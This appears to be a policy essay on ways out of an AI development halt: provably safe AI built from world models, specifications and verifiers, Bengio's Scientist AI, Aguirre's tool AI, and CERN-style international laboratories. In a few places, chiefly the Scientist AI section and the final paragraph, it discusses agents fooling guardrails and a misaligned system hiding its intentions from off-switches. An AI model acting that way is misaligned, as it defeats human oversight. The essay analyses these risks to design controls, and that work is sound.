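*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a change in AI like the one that made bridges safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. After engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. AI developers now rely mostly on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

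A guaranteed safe system would have three parts besides the AI. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a firm upper limit on the chance that it does not. The AI can remain a black box, since the proof may concern only what it is allowed to do.

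Each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the proof holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | The impressions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of everything people might want |
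| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | An automated search with a known limit on what it has missed | A proof short enough for people to read |

Nobody expects to reach the last column for a general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using different levels within one system, with strict models of the machinery and looser models of the people around it.

### What a proof would cover

Suppose that a neural network steers a robot around a warehouse, and that nobody understands how the network makes its decisions. The designers add a small program that applies the brakes when a person comes too close. Their safety specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches someone. Their world model consists of four assumptions:

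- The robot travels at no more than 2 meters per second, and its brakes reduce that speed by at least 2 meters per second every second.
- The brakes engage within 0.1 seconds of a warning from the sensor, and the neural network cannot disable them.
- The sensor sees everyone who approaches and misjudges their distance by at most 0.2 meters.
- People move at up to 2 meters per second, in any direction.

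The model allows people to take any path within the speed limit instead of predicting where they will go, and the proof has to hold for every such path. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behavior much the same way in larger systems, because an accurate model of people would be too complicated for anyone to understand.

The designers can now calculate when the robot must brake. It travels up to 0.2 meters before the brakes engage and another meter while stopping. This takes 1.1 seconds, during which a person could walk 2.2 meters toward it. Allowing 0.2 meters for the sensor's error brings the total to 3.6 meters. If the program brakes whenever the sensor gives a distance of 3.6 meters or less, the robot will have stopped before anyone reaches it. This holds whatever commands the neural network gives, including commands to drive into people.

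But the proof does not cover a wet floor, which would weaken the brakes. It also does not cover someone who runs at 5 meters per second, for whom the robot would have to brake at 6.9 meters, or someone who steps out from behind a shelf. The robot could also push a shelf onto a worker without violating the specification, which covers only contact with the robot. The designers could add running people to the world model, but the robot would then stand still much more of the time.

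The world model may also fail for reasons that nobody has thought of. If it has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the robot's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any second, the proof guarantees a 99% chance of safety over 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), but only 37% over a million seconds (less than twelve days). Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that systems monitor for signs that the world model is failing and switch to a simple backup if it is. Operators could also approve a system for only a short time before verifying it again.

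### AI systems that write proofs

Formal verification, the use of machine-checked proofs to show that a system meets its specification, used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if these systems make things up, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

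In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Human experts took six years to write a computer-checked proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem, which they finished in 2012.

The following month, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes. For those inputs,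 the program will exit normally without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check.

The comparison with seL4 makes this progress look slightly larger than it was. The seL4 proof shows that the software does what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs mostly show that programs do not crash, and a program that does not crash can still give wrong answers. Still, 123 libraries is a lot of software, and the methods are spreading. The libraries ran in a mathematical model of RISC-V, a fairly simple chip design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported an end-to-end proof for a program on x86 chips, which are harder to model and much more common.

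Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that AI would do much of the work of proving things, so part of their plan is further along than many people expected. They imagined a specialized AI that knew mathematics and computer science but almost nothing about the outside world, and so would have little opportunity to seek power. Claude is a general-purpose model. This hardly matters for the proofs themselves, since the checker verifies them the same way whoever wrote them. It matters more if the same AI also helps write the specification, because no checker can verify that a specification captures what people meant.

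Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code for the October project. Keles is very optimistic about the field but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. A proof covers only its own model and specification, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing these is now the hard part. This is bad news for guaranteed safe AI, since the model and specification were always its hardest parts.

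### From safe code to a safe world

People have hacked verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware they run on. In one kind of attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip over and over until the electrical disturbance changes data in a neighboring row. The proof about the software may be valid, but it assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 to extend proofs down to the hardware. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal, engineers would start with simple chips and sensors with proofs based on physics, including a guarantee that they reveal any tampering. They would combine these into larger systems and prove that each combination is safe. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary code that does the same job and is easier to verify.

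Neural networks are hard to verify because nobody writes them line by line. A programmer usually has some idea of what a piece of code should do, and a verifier can check the code against a description of it. No such description exists for the billions of numbers in a language model. Engineers might prove that the software that runs Claude never crashes, but that proof would not rule out Claude helping somebody plan a murder.

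A specification that rules out the murder would have to define harm. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable system starts looking for actions that comply with the list but still do damage.

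Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety have the same problem, because developers always have to decide what an AI should aim for. Ordinary training does rely on imperfect descriptions of what people want, but nobody calls the result a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest specifications that are stricter than necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This is a reasonable answer for a system with a narrow job, but it would rule out most of what makes a general assistant useful.

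The world model raises an even bigger problem. Even with a complete theory of physics, scientists could not tell whether a new molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that they have to discover by observation. A model of how an AI affects the economy would need to include how people react to what the AI tells them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can enter at many other stages, from memory to planning, and lead to unsafe decisions.

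Defenders of provably safe AI reply that an AI can take over the world only if it can make complicated plans that work, which requires an accurate understanding of the world. If such an understanding is possible, they argue, then so is a world model good enough to detect the plan. But the AI needs to find only one plan that works, while the proof has to cover every plan it might try. The AI's understanding could also take a form that no human can audit. The reply therefore shows that an adequate world model could exist, but not that people could build one and know that they had.

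Designers could account for ignorance by letting people in the model do almost anything, as in the warehouse. But the verifier would then have to allow for the possibility that a single sentence from the AI starts a war, so it would hardly ever approve one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research on learning world models with measurable errors as evidence that AI could combine learning with verification. That research may well help with robots and power grids, but it is much less clear that it would help with an AI that talks to a billion people.

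### A proof that rivals could check

Proofs have a big advantage as a way to end a halt because each country could check them itself. This would address the hardest problem Carlsmith raises, the lack of a neutral examiner between the United States and China. If an American company submitted a proof along with its system, Chinese officials could run their own checker, which takes only a few hundred lines of code to write. They would not have to trust the company or the American regulator. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which governments could ratify partly because each side could verify what the other was doing.

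The two governments would still have to agree on the specification and the world model. They might also need to see both in detail, along with enough of the system to confirm that the proof applied to it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes this match between the verified model and the actual system one of the main criteria for accepting a proof as evidence. Cryptography might help, since some techniques let a person prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Nobody has yet adapted them to anything as large as a safety case for advanced AI.

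The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to develop this kind of approval process. Its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI does.

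The plan has changed a lot since then. ARIA had intended to pay a dedicated team to train the necessary AI, but the leading companies' models improved faster than it expected. In an interview with ARIA (2025), one of the programme's leaders recalled thinking that the agency would probably not select any team. ARIA then cancelled that part of the programme. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that £18 million moved from training AI to building tools for proofs. Ammann also thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027.

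A halt would remove both reasons for this retreat. It would stop the leading models from getting further ahead, and it would require an international body that could make gatekeepers compulsory. But the tools ARIA is now paying for would not be enough to run such a body. Ammann expects trust to be concentrated in specifications and assumptions that people must still examine carefully, and lists who gets to choose acceptable risks as an open problem.

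### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also works on guaranteed safe AI, has proposed a non-agentic system, which would not act or have goals of its own in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would come up with explanations for what it observes, estimate how likely each one is, and use them to answer questions.

An agent chooses an output for its effects, so it has a reason to lie if lying gets it closer to its goal. Scientist AI should give an answer only because the evidence supports it, and the answer should be the same whether or not somebody is about to switch it off.

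The underlying method is Bayesian statistics. If *D* is all the available data and *T* is a possible theory, the probability of an answer to some question is

P(answer | *D*) = Σ P(answer | *T*) × P(*T* | *D*),

where the sum runs over all the theories. The system asks what each theory predicts and gives more weight to the theories that the data support. Nobody can do this exactly for a complicated world because there are far too many theories. Bengio's idea is to train a large neural network to sample theories in approximately the right proportions, and more training should bring it closer to the correct answer.

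This would help keep agents under control. Suppose that an AI agent at a chemical plant is about to open a valve. The pressure gauge shows a normal reading, and there is a 95% chance that it is working, in which case opening the valve has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak. There is a 5% chance that the gauge is stuck, in which case the chance of a leak is 40%. The overall risk is about 2.1% (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4). If the plant accepts a risk of at most 1%, Scientist AI blocks the action. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would put the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

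A guardrail like this needs a definition of harm, just as a proof does. It must also be hard to fool, because a much more capable agent could look for actions that it wrongly classifies as safe. The Scientist AI would therefore need to be about as capable as the agents it supervises. That is a good reason to build it before building stronger agents, and a halt would make this order possible.

The more basic objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask which of a thousand actions is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the answer and ask again. An ordinary program could automate this. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor had none, and better predictions would make it more dangerous. Supporters can reply that a predictor under tight security is safer than an agent that might try to escape, and that its operators could have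 it screen questions for dangerous uses. This is true as long as the operators are trustworthy and nobody steals the system. So Scientist AI would reduce the risk of an AI rebelling much more than the risk of people misusing it.

A predictor might also influence the world through its predictions. If a widely trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded in training for such forecasts could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers can avoid much of this by training it only on events that its answers cannot affect. But they would still have to check that training had produced an honest predictor, and such checks are a large part of the alignment problem that Scientist AI was supposed to avoid.

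LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, develops Scientist AI under Bengio's scientific direction. It hopes to use the system for scientific discovery, research on AI risks, and supervising agents. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate "core components" at scale. This suggests that the project had moved beyond theory but did not yet have a complete system. It is therefore too early to know whether such a predictor would be as capable as ordinary AI models, or how honest it would be.

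### Aguirre's tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to rule out AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence as this combination. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may do so better than any person but can do little else. Aguirre considers systems with one or two of the three properties manageable, and would have companies build these as tools that people control.

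The proposal does not depend on solving alignment. Aguirre thinks even perfectly obedient superhuman AI could put most people out of work and give a few companies enormous power. AI tools would help people do their jobs and could still bring better medicine and faster science.

To keep companies away from the dangerous overlap, governments would cap the compute used for both training and running AI. The cap on running AI goes further than MIRI's draft, which leaves the use of existing models mostly unrestricted. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Makers of safer tools would get some protection from this liability. Stronger systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed them.

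Tools may compete poorly with agents. A company whose AI can work unsupervised for a day will usually beat one whose AI needs a person to approve every step. Strict liability would offset some of that advantage, and an enforced cap would apply to every company. But the pressure to use agents would remain. A government that secretly allowed agents would gain more from them if everyone else used tools, and businesses would keep asking regulators to allow AI slightly more autonomy.

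Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to add. Making a narrow system general usually means training a new one, while making a general system autonomous may take only a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. A rule that allowed highly intelligent, general tools and relied on developers not to make them autonomous would have the same weakness as Scientist AI. Limiting generality would be safer, and companies could still build excellent systems for chemistry or translation. But many users would miss the general-purpose assistants they already have.

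The proposal has also become harder to carry out since March 2025, when Aguirre wrote that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties. AI agents have improved quickly since then, as measured by METR's time horizons. To keep the three properties apart, governments would probably have to restrict some existing products as well as future ones.

Tool AI is a deliberately incomplete plan for ending a halt. Aguirre accepts that people may eventually choose to build more powerful systems that are less like tools. He thinks they should do so only when they have enough scientific understanding and good enough institutions, and that humanity as a whole should decide. He does not specify how humanity would make that decision, so his conditions resemble those in the Statement on Superintelligence. Unlike the Statement, his plan would give people something useful while they waited. People with good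 medical tools might tolerate a long halt more easily, and AI tools could help them design the institutions that the decision requires.

### Does this work need a halt?

Much of this work is already happening without a halt. Claude's proofs came from a company racing to build better models, and were possible partly because its models had improved so much. If governments had stopped AI development in 2023, the cost of formal verification would probably have fallen much more slowly. Some results of this work would make a halt easier to enforce. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or stop after a certain time, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. None of these requires a model of the whole world, and companies could start work on them now.

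A verified gatekeeper for general-purpose AI would need years of work on specifications and world models, and faster proof-writing speeds up only part of that work. A company that waited for one, or that limited itself to predictors or tools, would fall behind. These designs therefore need either a halt or strict regulation that applies to everyone, mainly to stop less careful developers from building powerful agents first. A halt would now do little harm to the research on proofs, at least, because existing models already write proofs well and people could keep using them.

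MIRI's draft treaty would permit some of this research and forbid some of it. Engineers could use existing models to verify software, and they could build specialized tools within the limits on training. But inspectors would have good reason to classify Scientist AI as research on making general-purpose AI more capable, because it is supposed to learn about the whole world, use a new training method, and become at least as capable as the agents it supervises. The same goes for some work on world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* presents verifiable world models as a route to AI agents that improve themselves, which is close to what the ban is meant to prevent.

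The draft's exemptions could solve this if officials were willing to use them. The officials would have to judge whether a training run was likely to produce a harmless predictor or the main component of a dangerous agent, and the two might look identical until someone connected the predictor to the outside world. A general exemption for "safe" designs would be easy to abuse, since every developer would describe its design that way. Governments might prefer to allow such training only in a joint laboratory, where they could monitor the work and control who used the result.

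## A single international project modeled on CERN

Some advocates of a halt would build their whole plan around a joint international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one facility for developing advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. MIRI's conditions for lifting its halt include a globally monitored project, but Scher and colleagues did not write one into their draft.

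The consortium would keep its monopoly by controlling compute. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to refuse any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a ceiling MIRI's team later chose too. Governments would lower the ceiling as methods improved. They would also keep a directory of AI chips and stop exporting the chips to countries that stayed out of the consortium or broke its rules.

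Researchers would first try to build a provably safe system as capable as existing models (GPT-4, at the time). If they succeeded, they would slowly make it more capable. If they could not prove it safe, they would stop and wait for new evidence. They would begin with narrow scientific tools, such as successors to AlphaFold (DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes), and move on to general systems later.

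This is a more definite exit from the halt than most proposals offer, because development never returns to competing companies. The halt stays in force outside the laboratory while the laboratory goes through something like Carlsmith's series of gates. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would judge the proofs, and they set aside how to get governments to agree to the moratorium.

They acknowledge other weaknesses. Safer designs may be less capable, and progress on them could be slow. The laboratory might also discover how to get the same abilities from a smaller neural network, and anyone who applied that discovery to the largest networks could build something much more dangerous. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A single site might also discourage different approaches to safety, so they suggest an alternative: a network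 of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although that would be harder to secure.

### ControlAI's plan

Miotti, who now runs ControlAI, has returned to the idea several times. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, combined the consortium with a global cap on training compute and a requirement for developers to show that their risks are acceptable. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) fits a joint laboratory into a longer plan with three phases:

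- **Phase 0, safety.** Countries pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, stability.** International institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or because of rogue projects.
- **Phase 2, flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and use this knowledge to build "transformative AI" that people control.

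In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti agrees with the interviewer that the ban should in principle last until people have solved the problem, so the 20 years are not an expiry date. He calls the number a forcing function because it makes the authors check whether their measures would really stop superintelligence for that long, instead of just hoping they would help. The number also allows for how slowly governments act. Miotti thinks the work could take less time if everything went well.

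In Phase 0, regulators would ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can escape from its computer environment, and AI whose abilities its developers cannot limit in advance. Large models would need a license. An AI that outperformed human remote workers would count as over the compute threshold, however little compute it had used. That rule would cover systems whose better methods let them stay under a compute limit, and it might also cover some models people use now.

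Miotti would also limit the computing power of each data center, so that inspectors could calculate a "breakout time", or how long a cheater would need to complete a banned training run. For example, a site limited to 10²⁰ operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100 chips at full speed) would need about three years for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. Smuggling in another 100,000 chips would cut this to about a year and a half, still leaving inspectors some time to notice.

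Phase 1 would create two main institutions. An International AI Safety Commission, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor compute and check that each country enforced its licenses. A joint laboratory, called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), could do more advanced research than private companies and would share the results with member states after showing they were safe.

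GUARD could build AI that automates much of science and ordinary work, but not superintelligence. This is an important change from the 2023 consortium, whose designers set no upper limit on what it might eventually build. GUARD would give countries a reason to put up with a long ban, as Aguirre's tools would, but it would not end the ban.

The limit would be hard to apply. Miotti says that with a mature science of intelligence, people could find the point at which AI becomes too capable to control and stop well short of it. But that science would come in Phase 2, and GUARD would start work in Phase 1. For some years its staff would be building the most capable AI in the world without a reliable way to tell how close they were to that point.

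ControlAI now campaigns on the ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international agreement, with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone who stays outside. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* favors conditional agreements, so that no country has to stop alone. Miotti demands a prohibition again in a September 2026 article. The June article does not mention a joint laboratory, the length of the ban or conditions for lifting it, so a government that acted on that article alone would have no plan for ending the ban. ControlAI may still want GUARD, since an opinion article has little room for institutional design.

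### What CERN does and does not show

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it now has 25 members. They pay roughly in proportion to national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget. Each member has one vote on the governing council. A simple majority settles most questions, but appointing a director-general takes two-thirds of the members, and admitting a new member takes all of them. The convention bars CERN from military work and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its employees had invented.

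CERN is good evidence that governments can share the cost of a large laboratory for decades and that scientists from many countries can run it together. CERN's other features transfer less well to AI development.

*Openness.* If a laboratory close to superintelligence published its methods, it would help people build the same thing elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to be one of the most secure facilities on Earth, cut off from the internet. Work would be compartmentalized, and staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people while the US military hid its work on the atomic bomb from the public. The Soviet Union still learned of the work through spies inside the project, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

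Even a very low rate of betrayal adds up. Suppose that 1,000 people know the laboratory's secrets and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on in any year. The chance of getting through a year without a leak is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the chance of getting through five is under 1%. Dividing the secrets among staff would limit what each spy could reveal, and the moratorium would deprive outsiders of the compute needed to use the secrets, though they would be more useful to a government that had hidden some chips.

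CERN can easily keep its promise to avoid military work because armies have little use for a particle collider. But an AI that is excellent at finding software flaws is useful for attack as well as defense, whatever the AI laboratory's charter allows. Miotti accepts that tools for chemistry and biology could help someone design a pathogen, and would release some of them only to member governments.

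Hausenloy and colleagues compare the consortium's monopoly with CERN's control of the Large Hadron Collider. But CERN never asked anyone else to stop building or running colliders. The United States ran a rival collider until 2011, and any country may build a larger one. Most don't because it costs too much and the reward is knowledge that CERN will publish anyway. Several AI companies can already afford to train the most advanced models and expect to profit from them, so only enforcement would hold them back.

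CERN's council can take away the vote of a member that falls too far behind on its payments, or expel a member that breaks its obligations. Those penalties are enough for a physics laboratory. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969 (Spain later rejoined), and neither departure endangered anyone. But if a major power left an AI consortium, its scientists could take home knowledge of the world's most advanced AI methods.

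Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a founding member of CERN, and the United States is still only an observer. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. A joint AI laboratory could hardly exclude China or the United States in a crisis, because the excluded country would have a strong reason to restart its own program.

### The Baruch Plan, Intelsat and ITER

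Other international projects come closer to an AI laboratory in some respects:

| Project | Rival powers | Work outside the project | Voting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Meant for both the United States and the Soviet Union | An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work | No veto over punishing violators | Never adopted |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States, without the Soviet Union | Allowed, though members later had to avoid doing Intelsat serious economic harm | According to investment | Became a private company in 2001 |
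| ITER, 2006 | The United States, China, Russia and four other members | Allowed | Mostly by consensus | Still under construction |

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to the United Nations, is the closest match because it combined a monopoly with inspections. It failed largely because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A similar dispute would be likely over AI. The leading country would want to see inspections work before it handed over its best models, and the country behind would not want to freeze its own program until it had access to them.

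The United States had an obvious reason to join Intelsat, which ran communications satellites. The American company Comsat began with about 61% of the votes, although it needed some other members to agree to major decisions. Similar vote weighting might attract the United States to an AI project, but it would probably deter China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and started a separate satellite organization.

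ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that the United States, China and Russia can build something advanced together. Cooperation is easier because commercial fusion is still distant and the reactor would not give any member a decisive military advantage. Members supply many of the parts themselves, partly so that their industries learn how to make them, whereas a monopoly on dangerous AI requires keeping such knowledge from spreading. ITER is also very slow. In 2006 its planners expected to switch it on in 2016, and by 2024 they had postponed the start of research to 2034. A delay that long would not harm an AI laboratory under a secure halt, but many halts would probably break down before it ended.

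### Europe's versions of a CERN for AI

In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually means a public investment to help the continent catch up. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for this in *CERN for AI* on grounds of economic performance, security and strategic autonomy. Its later *Building CERN for AI* also emphasizes trustworthy systems. These schemes would pool money, researchers and computers but would not stop anyone else from developing AI.

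Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the idea at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The Commission's project so far is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which launched that November with €107 million for a pilot (ERA Portal Austria, 2025). CERN, by comparison, spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that connects existing research groups instead of moving them to one site. In June 2026 it was still in its pilot phase, and the Commission was recruiting an advisory board for it (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

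European supporters of a real laboratory are disappointed. A commentary published by Science|Business accuses the Commission of playing with words and says its initiatives fall far short of what is needed. In *The RAISE trilemma*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that RAISE could become "everything and nothing at once" if it lacks focus. It would prefer an independent institution with a central hub for basic research and a network of programs across Europe.

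The European Commission is also trying to speed up European AI development. Its *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to fund one project to train an advanced European model. The target is at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, training a model that size would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used all its parameters at every step, roughly twenty times the ceiling that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for everyone outside their consortium. A government could therefore consistently support a European "CERN for AI" and oppose a halt.

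### Whether the race would continue inside

Critics of the consortium object that a dangerous system is equally dangerous whoever builds it. One critic argued that if the compute ceiling is so low that training above it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If nobody can be sure that training above it is safe, the critic argued, an international laboratory should not exceed it either, however good its security.

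Supporters reply that a ceiling marks the point beyond which developers need to take more care than a race allows, not a sudden change from safe to deadly. A laboratory without competitors could spend five years checking one system, or cancel it, without worrying that another company would go ahead. This seems right as long as the moratorium holds. If the staff suspect that a secret project is catching up, they will be in much the same position as a company leading a race today.

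The laboratory could also face pressure from its own members and staff to move quickly. Governments that had given up profitable industries would expect results, and its scientists would have spent their careers preparing for the next step. One reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions, partly to make it more productive. That would help pay for the work, but it would also give GUARD the commercial incentive to rush that the plan is supposed to remove. A fixed public budget, like CERN's, would be safer.

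GUARD's ban on superintelligence makes the dilemma less severe, provided the staff can tell which systems the ban covers. The dilemma is worse for the 2023 consortium, which forbids continuing without a proof of safety, because nobody knows how to write such a proof for a general-purpose AI. The laboratory might spend decades on narrow tools if the rule stayed in force, and if its governors relaxed the rule, the plan would depend mostly on the quality of their judgment.

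### Who approves the next step

A joint laboratory could avoid Carlsmith's problem of the missing neutral examiner. American and Chinese scientists who had built a system together could both read its safety case without exposing national secrets. But this works only if both countries have full access. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many countries take part in the moratorium and far fewer in the most advanced research. A government whose scientists were kept out of that research would have to take the others' word that the system was safe.

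The laboratory should not approve its own work. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, would have a council make the main political decisions, a commission provide scientific advice, an agency set and monitor standards, and a separate body settle disputes. Only the joint laboratory could develop "very high-risk" AI, and even it could not develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

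The voting rule would still matter a great deal. Suppose three teams of examiners review each system, and each team independently makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, whether the system is safe or dangerous. If approval takes two votes, a dangerous system passes about 10% of the time and a safe one about 90%. If it takes all three, a dangerous system passes less than 1% of the time, but a safe one passes only about half the time. Unanimity is better when approving a dangerous system could be fatal, but it also gives each government a veto, which one of them could use to hold up a safe system until it got something else it wanted.

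These figures assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. Examiners who rely on one laboratory's tests could all miss the same flaw, so separate tests would be worth paying for.

Approval by several countries does not require a shared laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. Companies could keep their own laboratories, but the auditors would then have to deal with Carlsmith's problem.

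### Sharing the results

Hausenloy and colleagues say that members would share the benefits equitably. A scientific discovery is fairly easy to share, because giving it to one more country costs almost nothing. Dividing large profits from general-purpose AI would be difficult. An equal payment to each country would give the average Icelander more than 3,000 times as much as the average Indian. Payments in proportion to contributions would go mostly to countries that are already rich, and payments in proportion to population might not satisfy the governments that paid for the laboratory.

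Some benefits would also be too dangerous to share freely. In the podcast interview, the host asked why Nigeria should believe it would ever receive them. Miotti replied that the laboratory could release safe results widely and restrict others to member governments. That is sensible, but somebody would have to decide which results were safe for Nigeria, and a government that had given up its own advanced AI would have little bargaining power. Nigeria might reasonably ask for the treaty to guarantee some benefits, such as access to medical tools.

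### Would states give up their own programs?

The offer is attractive to most countries because they have no prospect of building the most advanced AI alone, and the consortium would give them some influence over it. But the moratorium depends mainly on the United States and China, which have the most to give up.

Recent American policy makes such a project look less likely. Earlier in 2026, as Miotti describes, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, and the company had to switch them off. A government that does not want foreigners to use these models is unlikely to let Chinese scientists help build their successors. Supporters could answer that this shows the government takes the danger seriously, and that fear of losing control might eventually outweigh the wish to stay ahead.

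China's reasons for taking part could weaken over time. A reviewer who tested *A Narrow Path* against Chinese politics argued that a country that still needs foreign chips has more to lose by breaking a treaty than one that makes its own. The reviewer suggested offering China prestigious positions in GUARD and committing early to share the wealth from AI. Such offers would probably work best before either China or the United States felt able to win alone.

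### One laboratory's power

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, cites the prospect of a joint laboratory as a reason not to ban superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute reports that he thinks a ban would in practice require a "sanctioned venue" where governments developed it. Governments already have armies and police, and Ball considers giving a group of them sole control of superintelligence the worst possible way to build it.

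Ball's objection assumes that the ban must lead to superintelligence, but MIRI's draft halts development without creating a laboratory, and GUARD would have to stop before superintelligence. The objection is strong against the 2023 consortium, though. Miotti answers that such technology concentrates power by default, since whoever controls it can automate much of the economy, and that a treaty obligation to share the results is better than leaving control to one company or country. This is a fair comparison with an unrestrained race, but it is less persuasive against Plan A, which Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes as involving "multiple companies across multiple countries", because a corrupt company would have equally capable rivals.

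A joint project could have internal checks too. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* describes an international organization that controls advanced computing, while states keep collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, can intervene individually. These powers could deter a director who wanted to seize power. They would do less against a misaligned system that had learned to hide its intentions, because governments would see no reason to use the switches until it was too late.

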